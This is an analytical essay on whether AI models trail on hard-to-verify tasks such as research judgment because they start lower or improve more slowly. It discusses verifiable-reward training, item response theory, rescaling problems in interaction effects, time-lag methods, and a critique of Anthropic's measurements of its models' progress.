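# Does AI lag on hard-to-verify tasks because it starts lower or because it improves more slowly?

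## The question and why the answer matters

AI systems do better on work that a computer can mark than on work that takes judgment. A computer can mark a lot of mathematics and programming by checking proofs line by line and running code against tests. Choosing a research question or weighing a philosophical argument takes judgment, and no program can measure how well someone has done it. The two kinds of work are usually called verifiable and hard-to-verify tasks, and few researchers doubt that AI performs worse on the second kind.

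The newest measurements are consistent with a lag on hard-to-verify tasks. METR, a nonprofit that tests how long a task AI models can complete, updated its best-known chart in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, some abilities were still growing exponentially while models remained weaker at judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

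These results show how well models perform now but not how fast they are improving, so two explanations could account for the gap. Models may have started further back on judgment but improved at it as quickly as at code, in which case their judgment is now roughly where their coding was some time ago. Or they may be improving more slowly at judgment, in which case the gap widens every month. Both could also be true.

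People close to the work disagree about whether AI improves more slowly on hard-to-verify tasks. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that every capability it can measure, including "squishier" ones, has followed the same curve. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a spring 2026 Redwood Research essay on software engineering (SWE), Ryan Greenblatt says that taste and judgment are improving "substantially slower" than models' general ability to carry out tasks.

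### Level, rate and lag

A task is verifiable if someone can check its result easily and reliably, usually with a program such as a unit test, which runs a piece of code and compares its output with the correct one. A task is hard to verify if judging the result takes expert opinion, a lot of money or a long wait. Checking can take little effort even when the task itself is laborious. *LLM’s Verification Problem* (Yang, 2026) gives web search as an example. Finding the right page takes work, but one click shows whether the address a model returned is real.

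Having a definite right answer is also different from being easy to verify. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner gives two examples in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*. Whether a certain reaction will produce a certain substance has a definite answer, but finding it takes a laboratory. A poem that must obey a set of constraints has no single correct version, but it is easy to check whether it meets them.

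Level means how capable models are in a domain at a given date. Rate of improvement, or slope, means how much that capability changes per month or year on a stated scale. METR's scale is the time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. A time lag is the number of months by which one domain trails another in reaching the same point. People usually mean a time lag when they call judgment "a year behind" code.

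### Why a checker might change the speed

The standard reason to expect faster progress on verifiable tasks is a training method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *ReSyn* (2026) describes the training loop. The training program draws a question, and the model writes several candidate answers. A verifier marks each answer 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. The program then adjusts the model to make answers like the correct ones more likely and answers like the wrong ones less likely, and draws another question.

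Automatic checking is appealing mainly because no person has to read the model's attempts. Toner explains that with human graders, a model gets only as many attempts as the company can pay people to mark, and harder problems need scarcer, more specialised graders. With an automatic checker, the main limit is computing power.

A checker also helps after training. A model can attempt the same problem many times and submit whichever answer passes. Redwood Research describes AI agents that write their own tests for a large piece of software and then keep fixing the code until it passes, so a bad decision does little lasting harm. An agent choosing a research direction has no comparable test to run.

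In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Jason Wei proposes a general rule that the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to train AI to do it. His evidence is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them. There is little evidence of how fast models improved on hard-to-verify tasks, because, as Wei notes, a benchmark without quick, agreed checking would struggle to become popular. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* has the same limitation. Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that progress on harder-to-check tasks may not have sped up.

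The method has limits even on tasks whose answers can be checked. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey of these training methods, points out that correct answers may be rare, which leaves the model little to learn from, and that a verifier's reward usually captures only a narrow notion of quality. For example, code that passes every test can still be hard to maintain.

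### Does the improvement spill over?

This leaves open what happens to tasks without a checker. In 2025 Toner reduced the uncertainty to two questions. Where outside mathematics and coding can developers automatically grade answers to hard problems? How much does improvement in automatically graded areas carry over to everything else? She argued that AI would progress rapidly across the board only if at least one of the answers turned out to be favorable for developers.

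She already saw some spillover. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, had learned to notice mistakes, back up and try again, and to break problems into parts. Those habits should help with almost any task. She guessed that automatic grading would extend to a few more domains, and that the resulting models would need only small, hand-picked sets of examples to do well in many others.

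Judgment would improve in step with code if spillover were complete, and would depend on other kinds of training if there were none. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test of the range between these extremes. They trained copies of a small base model, which had learned little beyond predicting text, on 5,000 prompts each, changing only the prompts and the source of the reward.

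One copy was trained on competition mathematics, with a program checking its final answers. It also improved substantially on other tasks. Its score on a programming test rose from 58.5% to 82.9%, although the training set contained almost no programming, and its win rate against a reference model on a test of open-ended conversation rose from 4.3% to 29.9%. Another copy was trained on ordinary chat prompts and graded by a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people prefer. Its win rate on the conversation test reached 61.2%. More checkable data did not seem to close this gap, since a model that another team had trained with a verifier on 46 times as many prompts had a win rate of only 30.3%.

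If large models behave like this, training on checkable problems raises the level of performance in unchecked domains and then stops helping. The experiment is weak evidence that they do, because the base model had barely learned to hold a conversation and so had many easy gains available, another language model did the judging, and pleasant conversation is very different from research judgment. Another of its results points the other way. The chat-trained copy, which never saw a reference answer, scored 79.2% on a standard mathematics test, against 79.8% for the copy trained with a program checking its answers. A learned grader may therefore be able to replace a checker to a large extent, at least where its scores happen to track quality, and that would be good news for developers on the first of Toner's questions.

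### Four patterns and one forecast

Suppose models have a time horizon of 16 hours in domain A, which is verifiable, and one hour in domain B, which is not. Both figures are hypothetical, but the one for A is realistic. Anthropic reports that METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for one of Anthropic's models, and that the length of software tasks models can complete doubles about every four months. When will models reach 16 hours in domain B?

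B has to double four times, from 1 to 16. If B only started lower and doubles every four months, as A does, that takes 16 months. If B improves more slowly and doubles every 12 months, it takes four years.

The two cases can look identical today. If A has been doubling every four months all along, it passed the one-hour mark 16 months ago, so B is 16 months behind in both cases. That lag predicts how long B will take to reach A's current level only if both improve at the same rate. If B improves more slowly, the lag keeps growing, and by the time B reaches 16 hours, A will have doubled twelve more times, to about 65,000 hours, or some thirty years of full-time work.

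A one-off jump in A alone can look like a difference in slope. Say A and B start level and both double every eight months for two years, but partway through, companies begin training on checkable problems, which gives A two extra doublings at once. After the jump, A and B improve at the same rate again. Over the two years, though, A has doubled five times and B three times, so anyone who draws a straight line from start to finish will get a doubling time of just under five months for A against eight for B, and wrongly predict that the gap will keep widening. This scenario is plausible because large-scale training of this kind arrived rather suddenly. OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models in September 2024.

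Finally, B may have a lower ceiling. It could keep pace with A for a year and then flatten out at eight hours. It would then never reach 16, and both forecasts would be wrong. Anthropic thinks a stall is unlikely but allows that more computing power and data might not produce the judgment of a great researcher. A ceiling is hard to predict because the curves look parallel until B gets close to it, and even then B seems only to be improving more slowly.

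The difference between these patterns matters most for forecasts of AI that does AI research. Anthropic says Claude can already match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in choosing what to aim for. If models' ability to choose goals trails their ability to run experiments by a steady 16 months, the people who choose goals now have about that long before models do it as well as they run experiments today. If it improves more slowly, people may keep setting the direction for years while the experiments themselves get much faster. Governments and companies would prepare quite differently for these two cases.

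### Several kinds of hard to verify

So far we have treated B as a single domain, which makes "hard to verify" seem like a more coherent category than it is. The term covers every task that can't be easily checked, and these tasks have little in common.

Wei lists five properties that make a task suitable for training: people agree on what a good solution is, checking a solution takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the results closely match real quality, and the check can rank solutions rather than only pass or fail them. A task can lack any one of these and still have the other four.

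Some checking takes a lot of money or work. An idea for training a large model can be tested by anyone who pays for the training run. Fact-checking an essay may take more work than writing it. Other checking is slow. Wei's example is a new diet, which takes one sentence to propose and years to test. A strategy memo is similar, since it gets easier to grade once its predictions have come true or failed.

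Checking can also be subjective, meaning that the judges' verdict is the only ground truth. This can be easy to do. For example, to learn whether people find a joke funny, one can ask them. Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, classes verification as cheap when the ground truth is human judgment and expensive when it is a fact about the outside world.

Two further distinctions cut across these. *Benchmarking Real Work* calls a task fuzzier the harder it is to evaluate, and includes tasks with unclear goals, which leave nothing definite to check against. Redwood Research sets apart tasks that a company can check during training but that the AI cannot easily check while it works. Greenblatt's impression is that most of the advantage disappears between fully checkable tasks and these, and that the further drop to tasks that are hard for everyone to check is much smaller.

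The choice of category changes what a study compares with code. For expensive tasks, the slope may depend on budgets, because a company that spends more can buy more checks. For slow tasks, feedback reaches developers late, which could produce a steady lag without any difference in slope. An evaluator can avoid the wait by using old cases with known outcomes, but a model may have read about those outcomes. For subjective tasks, the score depends on the graders as well as the model. If graders become more demanding as they get used to better work, the curve will flatten even if the models are improving as fast as ever. A single task can also belong to two categories. METR's staff were giving an opinion when they rejected the models' evaluation designs, but whether the designs were useful could also become clear over time, so the task is both subjective and slow.

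A task can also look unverifiable because models are so bad at it. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* gave 12 models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, three attempts each at reproducing a published AI safety experiment in which two debating programs reveal pixels of a handwritten digit to a judge. Judged only on whether the reproduction was correct, almost every attempt failed until GPT-5, and then the ability seemed to appear all at once. But measured against a list of 14 requirements, the models had been improving since GPT-3.5. In 2023 the attempts were so far off that an automatic check would have found almost no difference between them.

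This was one task, mostly code, and someone could specify in advance what a correct answer had to contain, so it is poor evidence that research taste has been improving unnoticed. But it does somewhat weaken METR's result, because models would produce zero useful designs whether they were improving steadily but were not yet good enough, or not improving at all.

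## What a growth curve can and cannot identify

"Starts lower" and "improves more slowly" are claims about two different numbers in one equation. If capability grows steadily, the level that models have reached in domain d at time t is

capability = a_d + b_d · t

where a_d is the level at time zero and b_d is the gain per year. If judgment started lower than coding, its a is smaller. If it improves more slowly, its b is smaller.

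The value of a depends on which date counts as time zero. Suppose coding and judgment both stood at 10 in 2022, and coding gains three units a year while judgment gains one. If time zero is 2022, they start level. If it is 2024, judgment starts four units behind, at 12 against 16, and if it is 2020, judgment starts four units ahead. The starting gap is the same for every date only if the slope, b, is the same in both domains. Only then is "it just started lower" a complete explanation, and otherwise a claim about the starting level needs a date. A sensible date here is late 2024, when the first reasoning models came out, because the argument about automatic checking concerns what happened once companies were training on checkable problems at scale.

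A harder problem is that evaluators observe scores, such as the percentage of tasks a model completes, rather than capability itself. Steady gains in capability need not produce steady gains in scores.

### Turning scores into ability

A model that already scores 95% can't gain ten percentage points, however much better it gets. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so they can still show improvement near the ends of the percentage scale. A model that succeeds on 73% of tasks succeeds about 2.7 times for every failure. That ratio is its odds, and the natural logarithm of the odds, here about 1, is its log-odds. A score of 50% means odds of one to one and log-odds of 0. Scores of 88% and 95% correspond to log-odds of about 2 and 3, and scores of 27%, 12% and 5% to about −1, −2 and −3. Each increase of 1 in log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7, but it covers far fewer percentage points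 near 0% or 100% than near 50%.

Psychologists who design tests use log-odds in item response theory (IRT), which predicts whether a test-taker will get a question right:

chance of success = σ(discrimination × (ability − difficulty))

The formula subtracts the question's difficulty from the test-taker's ability and multiplies the difference by the question's discrimination, which measures how sharply success depends on ability. The result is the log-odds of success, which the function σ converts to a probability. With an ability of 2, a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 1, the log-odds are 1 and the chance of success is 73%. If the discrimination were 2, the chance would be 88%. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50% whatever the discrimination.

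*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) applies the same formula to whole benchmarks. A benchmark's difficulty is the capability at which a model scores 50%, and its discrimination reflects how much the tasks vary in difficulty. When they vary a lot, scores climb slowly as models improve, whereas tasks of about equal difficulty make scores rise sharply once models are capable enough.

Putting the growth equation into the IRT formula shows how little a single curve can establish. The log-odds of success at time t are

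discrimination × (a_d + b_d · t − difficulty)

Making the test one unit harder has the same effect on every score as lowering a by one unit. Scores on a judgment test therefore can't show whether models started with poor judgment or the test is hard. The slope has the same problem, because the yearly gain in log-odds is the test's discrimination times b. A shallow curve could mean that models are improving slowly or that the test does a poor job of separating good models from bad ones. The second is likely when graders disagree. An index that assumes a single ability behind every test, such as Epoch AI's capability index, removes this ambiguity only by attributing a shallow curve to the test.

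### Equal progress that looks unequal

Percentages can be misleading even when both tests are good. In this made-up example, models gain one log-odds unit a year in both domains, but judgment starts three units lower.

| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, log-odds | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Coding, score | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% |
| Judgment, log-odds | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 |
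| Judgment, score | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% |

In the first year, coding gains 23 points and judgment gains 7, so judgment seems to be improving less than a third as fast. In the second year, both gain 15. In the third, judgment gains 23 and coding gains 7, so judgment seems to be catching up fast. The gap between the scores widens from 45 points to 61 in the first year, stays at 61 in the second, and shrinks back to 45 in the third. Researchers who each studied a different year would reach different conclusions about the rate of improvement, even though the underlying slopes were equal throughout.

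Equal gains in percentage points can also correspond to different rates of improvement in log-odds. If coding goes from 50% to 60% while judgment goes from 5% to 15%, coding gains 0.4 log-odds units and judgment gains 1.2, so judgment is improving three times as fast on this scale.

The example was built to give straight lines in log-odds, so it does not show that log-odds are the correct scale and percentages a distorted one. Another example could give straight lines in percentages, in the logarithm of working time or on some other scale.

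### Slope differences that a new scale removes

Psychologists studying memory worked through this problem decades ago. They call it an interaction when the effect of one thing depends on another. If AI improves more slowly on hard-to-verify tasks, that is an interaction, because the effect of a year's progress depends on the kind of task.

Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, imagined an experiment that tests people's memory after 5 or 20 seconds. Their chance of answering correctly falls further under one study condition than under the other, so forgetting seems faster in that condition. But psychologists care about how much information remains in memory, which the chance of a correct answer measures only indirectly. Loftus drew four curves that could relate the two, and in all of them more information meant a better chance of answering correctly. Every curve fitted the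 same four data points. Under two of them, forgetting was faster in the condition where scores fell further, under another it was equally fast in both conditions, and under the last it was slower where scores fell further.

Each curve amounts to a monotone rescaling, which replaces scores with other numbers in the same order. Such a rescaling can often create or remove a difference in slopes. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a 100-kilometer trip, where speeding up from 40 to 50 kilometers an hour saves 30 minutes, while speeding up from 60 to 70 saves only about 14. The two changes are equal when measured by speed but not by travel time, and neither measure is wrong.

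No rescaling can remove an interaction in which the order changes. For AI, this would mean that judgment overtook coding, or that models got worse at judgment while getting better at coding. But people in this debate usually describe coding as ahead throughout and both as improving, and a different scale could remove the difference between the two slopes.

If models improved at coding but made no progress on judgment, no rescaling could, in principle, turn that into equal progress. But Wagenmakers and colleagues label such cases "borderline" because it is very hard to show that a change is exactly zero, especially when the test is much too difficult. METR's count of zero useful evaluation designs would also be a borderline case if the next few models scored zero too.

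Experts often overlook that an interaction can depend on the scale. When Wagenmakers and colleagues showed graphs of made-up experiments to 100 people, mostly psychology students and professors, only four recognized that one of the interactions did. They also found 66 significant interactions of the simplest kind in a year of articles from a journal on aging, and only four were clearly of the type that survives rescaling.

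Economists have found the same problem in children's test scores. Bond and Lang (2013), in *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K–3*, examined a gap in reading scores that appeared to grow between the start of kindergarten and third grade. Reading scores rank children, but ten points between weak readers need not reflect the same difference in ability as ten points between strong readers. Bond and Lang tried other scales that preserved the ranking. In one of two large surveys, plausible rescalings reversed the growth of the gap, and in the other they greatly reduced it.

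This is close to the AI case, with school grades in place of model releases and two groups of children in place of two kinds of task. The two groups differed on all of these scales, but the scores could not establish whether the gap was growing.

Wagenmakers and colleagues suggest repeating the analysis on several plausible scales and trusting a pattern more if it appears on all of them. They also recommend matching the groups so that both begin at the same score. An evaluator could choose easier judgment tasks, so that today's models score 50% on both the coding and judgment tests. If next year's models then scored 73% on coding and 60% on judgment, no single rescaling of the percentages could make the two gains equal. The evaluator would still have to show that the two tests separate stronger models from weaker ones equally well, since a judgment test that did so less well would produce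 the same result.

### Floors and ceilings

A test measures change best when its difficulty is close to the ability of the models taking it. In the IRT formula with a discrimination of 1, a model that scores 50% and improves by a tenth of a log-odds unit gains 2.5 percentage points. The same improvement adds half a point at 5% or 95%, and a tenth of a point at 99%.

Chance makes this worse. On a test of 100 independent questions, the standard error of a model's log-odds is about 0.2 units at a score of 50%, nearly 0.5 at 5%, and about 1 at 1%. One unit is a year of progress in the example above. More questions reduce the error at every score, but a test-writer with a fixed number must choose between questions of similar difficulty, which give precise measurements over a narrow range of ability, and questions of mixed difficulty, which give rough measurements over a wide range.

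Log-odds are infinite at 0% and 100%, so analysts have to substitute a finite value. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), which puts models on a common IRT-style scale, treats any score below 0.5% as 0.5% and any score above 99.5% as 99.5%. This is a reasonable fix, but it keeps the log-odds between about −5.3 and 5.3. A model could therefore go from hopeless to nearly competent with no change in its log-odds, as long as it still scored below 0.5%.

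Floors and ceilings can bias a comparison of domains in either direction. Progress will look slower than it is in judgment if models score near the bottom of the judgment test, or in coding if they score near the top of the coding test. Models have already reached the top of many coding and mathematics tests, and evaluators keep replacing these with harder ones, so a chart of the latest tests mostly shows the steep middle of the curve for those subjects. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) detects saturation by counting how many leading models score within a small margin of a benchmark's ceiling. With a margin of five points, three benchmarks in its panel saturated.

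Grading errors raise the lowest expected score and lower the highest. Suppose graders give the wrong verdict one time in five, at random. Perfect work then scores 80% and worthless work scores 20%. Models whose true success rate rises from 50% to 95% over three years will appear to rise from 50% to 77%. Converting to log-odds doesn't correct this. The true gain is about 3 units and the apparent gain is 1.2, so anyone who ignores the grading errors will conclude that progress is less than half as fast as it is. Such errors are most likely on hard-to-verify tasks, and an automatically checked test of the same models would be much less distorted.

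### Measuring the gap in months

Loftus returned to the problem in *Evaluating Forgetting Curves* (1985), with a method that avoids much of the trouble with scales. The paper begins with two lumps of the same radioactive material, one of 20 units and one of 10. The large lump loses more units per day, so someone who compares daily losses will think it decays faster. But after 0.69 days it has shrunk to 10 units, and from then on it decays exactly as the small lump did from the start. The two curves have the same shape, and the large lump's is 0.69 days behind the small lump's.

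Loftus therefore compared forgetting curves horizontally, by asking how long memory takes to fall from one score to a lower one and whether that time depends on how well people had learned the material. In a 1929 experiment, people who had practiced moderately took 3.0 days to go from remembering about 4.65 items to about 2.05, while people who had practiced more took 4.1 days for the same drop. The psychologists Slamecka and McElree had compared score losses over fixed periods and concluded that the amount of original learning made no difference to forgetting. Loftus applied the horizontal method to their data and to other data sets, and concluded that more learning made forgetting slower.

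The same method can compare rates of improvement. We find the dates on which the best models reached a given score in coding and in judgment, take the difference, and repeat this at a higher score. If the lag is the same at both scores, judgment is improving as fast as coding. If the lag is longer at the higher score, judgment is improving more slowly. Rescaling both curves in the same way can't change this result, because it doesn't change the dates on which they reach the same score.

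Measuring the lag in time gives "improves more slowly" a meaning that differs from the usual one and doesn't depend on the unit of the score. Suppose judgment scores 1 after one year, 2 after two, 4 after four and 8 after eight, and coding always scores double that. On this scale, coding improves twice as fast. On a logarithmic scale, the gap is constant, and both gain the same amount between any two dates. But judgment reaches 4 two years after coding did, and 8 four years after, so the lag is growing on either scale. The growing lag, rather than the constant logarithmic gap, matters to someone who wants to know when judgment will reach coding's current level.

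A lag also helps distinguish a one-off jump from a lasting difference in speed. In the earlier example, where the verifiable domain gained two extra doublings at once, the lag goes from zero to 16 months and stays there. But telling them apart takes several measurements after the jump, and companies adopted large-scale training on checkable problems only recently.

The method requires both domains to share a scale, and a coding test and a judgment test usually don't. In the table above, judgment reaches 50% three years after coding. That is a three-year lag only if a 50% score reflects the same ability on both tests. If the judgment test is three units harder, there is no lag. If it also discriminates half as well as the coding test, even the trend in the lag is unreliable. The log-odds on the judgment test then rise from −1.5 to 0 over the three years, and the apparent lag grows from a year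 and a half to three years even though the two abilities improve at the same speed.

An evaluator could use human performance as a common scale by recording when models first matched a typical professional in each domain and when they first matched a leading expert. The evaluator could also compare tasks by how long they take a person, since both domains have tasks that take an hour. Both scales are valid only if human performance is comparable across domains. The gap between a typical professional and a leading expert may be much larger in mathematics than in literary criticism, or graders may just be worse at seeing it in criticism. In either case, the dates on which models passed the two milestones would be further apart in mathematics, even if models improved equally fast in both domains.

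The method also needs the curves to overlap. Measuring how far judgment trails coding requires scores from when coding was as weak as judgment is now, and the old models from that time are often the worst measured. *The Price of Intelligence* found that its estimates were least precise for older models that few people had evaluated, although saturation had been expected to make them least precise for the newest models. As Loftus warned, dates are also imprecise near a test's floor, where the curve is so flat that a small error in the score shifts the date a lot.

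Even a lag that has been constant for years may change. *Learning-Forgetting Independence, Unidimensional Memory Models, and Feature Models* (Loftus and Bamber, 1990), a later defense of the method, showed that a constant lag follows if a single number fully describes the state of a person's memory. The paper compared this to a ladder, where everyone who comes down passes the same rungs. If a full description takes two or more numbers, memory is more like a mountain, where two people at the same height may take different paths down.

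A model that judges research ideas today about as well as an older model wrote code will not necessarily improve as the older model did. Automatic checking helped coding improve, and judgment may get no equivalent help, or help of a different kind. A measured lag describes how far behind judgment has been. Using it to forecast requires a separate argument that the causes of progress will be similar.

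### Is there a right unit?

All these difficulties would shrink if AI capability had a unit like the degree Celsius, but Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that it has none. One more degree is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale, whereas one more point on a benchmark may reflect a huge improvement or almost none. Lewis argues that without equal units, claims that AI is improving exponentially or stalling have no firm basis, because both depend on how large each improvement is.

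IRT can supply a consistent unit for comparing slopes, but the comparison still seems to depend on the S-shaped curve that the analyst assumes. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives a hypothetical IRT capability score as an example of an interval scale, on which equal distances mean equal amounts, as opposed to an ordinal scale, which establishes only an order. Lewis objects that the distances in such a score come from the assumed curve. Another curve might fit the benchmark results just as well and keep the models in nearly the same order, but put different distances between them.

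The choice of scale can determine whether progress looks linear or exponential, as chess ratings show. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that it is unclear which of the two describes progress in chess programs. In the Elo system, which rates players by their results against each other, a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of about ten to one. A program that gains 400 points every few years is therefore improving linearly in rating and exponentially in odds.

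The usual checks on a capability index don't settle the matter either. *The Price of Intelligence* reports a rank correlation of 0.88 between capability and release date across 757 models. This supports the index's ordering of the models, but any rescaling that preserved that order would give the same correlation. The paper acknowledges that almost any competent measure would pass such checks.

Comparing rates of improvement requires more of a scale than comparing levels. An ordinal scale can show that coding is above judgment, if both are on it, but not which is rising faster. This is also a problem for *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which proposes a way to detect accelerating progress and argues that a benchmark need only capture the rate at which capabilities change, not their level. A benchmark can omit some skills and still be useful for following a trend, but it can't measure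 a rate if its scale is only ordinal.

The best reply to Lewis is that a unit can be useful without being the true unit of capability. Lizka (2026), in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, agrees that calculations with most benchmark scores are meaningless, because the scores have no natural units. But Lizka is less concerned about measures that estimate a real quantity, such as METR's time horizons or studies of how much faster people work with AI help. Both are based on working time, which is a meaningful unit whatever capability turns out to be.

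Lewis thinks even hours give absurd results as a measure of capability. METR estimated a time horizon of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for the next version, Opus 4.6. If minutes were units of capability, that single update would have added more capability than the entire history of AI before it. This is a good argument against treating hours as capability, but it applies much less to an employer who wants to know how long a piece of work to hand over, because that question is about hours.

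Computing power is another unit with practical meaning. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* says Anthropic defines a doubling of the rate of progress as two years' worth of ordinary progress in one year. If an ordinary year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that use it three times as efficiently, the combined gain is ninefold, and a year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold gain. The definition works without anyone having to say how much better a ninefold gain makes a model, because it compares amounts of time.

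Money can serve the same purpose. Lewis considers economic measures the least bad available, because the price customers will pay for a better model shows how much they value the improvement, though not how large it is.

One can also tie scores to later outcomes. Bond and Lang, in *The Black-White Education-Scaled Test Score Gap in Grades K-7*, replaced each test score with the average amount of education that children with that score in that grade eventually completed. The gap still grew rapidly in the early school years, but after they corrected for measurement error, it was large and roughly constant. A similar scale for research judgment might replace each grader's mark with the average eventual success of the projects that received it. It would take years to build and would need the same correction, since noisy marks could again make the gap appear to change when it doesn't.

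Whether two slopes differ still depends on the choice among useful units. If the horizon rises from 16 hours to 32 in coding and from one hour to two in judgment, both have doubled, so someone estimating when judgment will reach 16 hours can treat them as improving at the same speed. For someone counting the hours of expert work that models can take on in a single task, coding has gained 16 hours and judgment has gained one.

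## Anthropic's claim that all skills follow the same curve, and its critics

Anthropic made its claim about a shared curve while explaining why it doubts that AI progress will stall. Apparent exponential growth may be the early part of an S-curve, which flattens later, but the company wrote that it had "not yet seen that curve bend." Its examples of squishier capabilities were code quality and success on open-ended tasks.

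Anthropic's claim that all skills follow the same curve works as an argument against a stall if every capability keeps rising without flattening, even if judgment improves at a third of the speed of coding. To show whether AI starts lower or improves more slowly on hard-to-verify tasks, "the same curve" would also have to mean equal slopes. Anthropic fits no curves that would establish this, and its evidence consists of separate measures, each with its own unit.

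| Measure | Checked by | Change | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of code that trains a small AI model | A program | 3 times the original speed to 52 times | May 2025 to April 2026 |
| Success in open-ended coding sessions | Claude | About 26% to 76% | Six months to May 2026 |
| Choosing a better next research step than a person did | Claude, with hindsight | 51% to 64% | November 2025 to April 2026 |
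| Quality of Claude's code compared with human code | Staff opinion | Somewhat worse to roughly equal | Late 2025 to mid-2026 |

The speed test provides the clearest series of results on a verifiable task. Every new model gets the same starting code and must make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast. The code-quality comparison is the loosest because it rests on what many employees believe, and Anthropic says its employees don't all agree.

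### Success in open-ended coding sessions

The 76% figure comes from Claude Code, which Anthropic's engineers use to hand programming work to Claude. Sessions fall into four groups, from trivial tasks to open-ended problems, where the request has no clear specification and the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like. A separate copy of Claude counts a session as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. The success rate in the open-ended group rose by 50 percentage points in six months.

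An open-ended task can still be easy to verify. Anthropic gives the example of a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude little more than some text and access to the computing cluster, and in about two hours Claude found the debugging flag responsible, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. The task was open-ended because nobody knew in advance where the fault was, but it was easy to check whether the crashes had stopped.

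The same goes for the company's most striking research result. Claude-powered agents worked on getting a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed about 23% in a week. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, so the agents always had a score to improve. If many open-ended sessions are like this, the rise to 76% mostly reflects progress on loosely specified work that is still fairly easy to check.

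People were also giving Claude different work. In an earlier survey, Anthropic's engineers and researchers most often used Claude to fix errors and learn their way around the company's code. By spring 2026, they were giving it whole investigations. Outside the company, the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025, Anthropic notes in a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions.

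A change in the mix of tasks can raise the success rate substantially even if the model stays the same. Suppose the open-ended group contains easier problems, which Claude solves 80% of the time, and harder ones, which it solves 20% of the time. If the easier problems go from a tenth of the group to nine-tenths, the success rate rises from 26% to 74%. A shift that extreme is unlikely, but a smaller one could account for part of the rise. But people who trust Claude more may also give it harder problems, in which case the true improvement was larger than the measured one. Anthropic warns that changing workloads can cause short-term fluctuations in this measure, and the rise took place over only six months.

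The definition of success is another problem, because a session may have no corrections either because the work was good or because nobody looked closely. Anthropic says that human code review has become a bottleneck as the volume of code grows. If engineers respond by checking less, corrections will fall and measured success will rise. The judge is also a Claude model, so it may miss the same faults the engineers do. Some faults also surface only later. Anthropic's engineers had missed the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website, and when the company ran an automated Claude review over its past code changes, it found that the review would have caught about a third of them.

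### Choosing the next step in an investigation

Anthropic's other main measure comes closer to testing research judgment. The company collected sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on an open-ended problem, such as why a model scored poorly on a benchmark. It found 129 moments when the researcher chose a direction that temporarily sent the session off course. It then gave Claude models only the work up to that point and had them propose a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. It rated the model's step better 51% of the time for Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview, its best in April 2026.

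Every model faced the same moments and the same human choices, so a changing workload can't explain this rise. The win rates themselves are much harder to interpret. A win rate of 51% would normally mean that the model is about as good as a person, but Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the person chose badly, and says the test isn't a like-for-like comparison for that reason. On a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If that figure holds for Mythos Preview, researchers would have to choose badly in about two-thirds of all moments for the model to beat them half the time overall.

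Anthropic used the second set to check the judge for bias, and the result rules out a judge that prefers whatever Claude wrote. The judge could still have a milder preference for Claude's work, which could grow if newer models write more persuasively. Readers can't tell whether it grew from one rounded figure for all the models.

The judge could also see where the researcher's step had led, but it had to guess where the model's suggestion would have led because nobody had carried it out. A suggestion that resembled the eventual solution would look good, while one that would have led to a different but equally good solution might not.

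The estimate of the 13-point rise is also imprecise because it rests on only 129 moments. Treating the two win rates as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 25 points. Using the same moments for both models probably narrows the interval somewhat, but the result is still compatible with either slow or fast improvement.

### Are the slopes equal?

Converting the percentages to log-odds allows a rough comparison. Success in open-ended sessions rose by 2.2 units in six months, and the next-step win rate rose by 0.5 units in five, so the first rose more than three times as fast per month. The two tests may differ in discrimination, so this doesn't prove that models' ability to finish sessions is improving faster than their ability to choose next steps. But it is hard to see how the two follow the same curve, except that both went up.

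Adding the speed test doesn't help, because it uses yet another scale. Going from 3 to 52 times the original speed takes a little over four doublings, or one every 2.7 months. Anthropic cautions that the size of the speedup depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved. There is also no way to convert doublings of running speed into better choices about what to try next.

The four groups of coding sessions are the closest to a matched comparison, since they share a tool and a method of judging. But they differ in difficulty rather than in how easily someone can check the result. Success on trivial tasks presumably has little room to rise, so the open-ended group would appear to catch up even if the underlying skills were improving equally fast.

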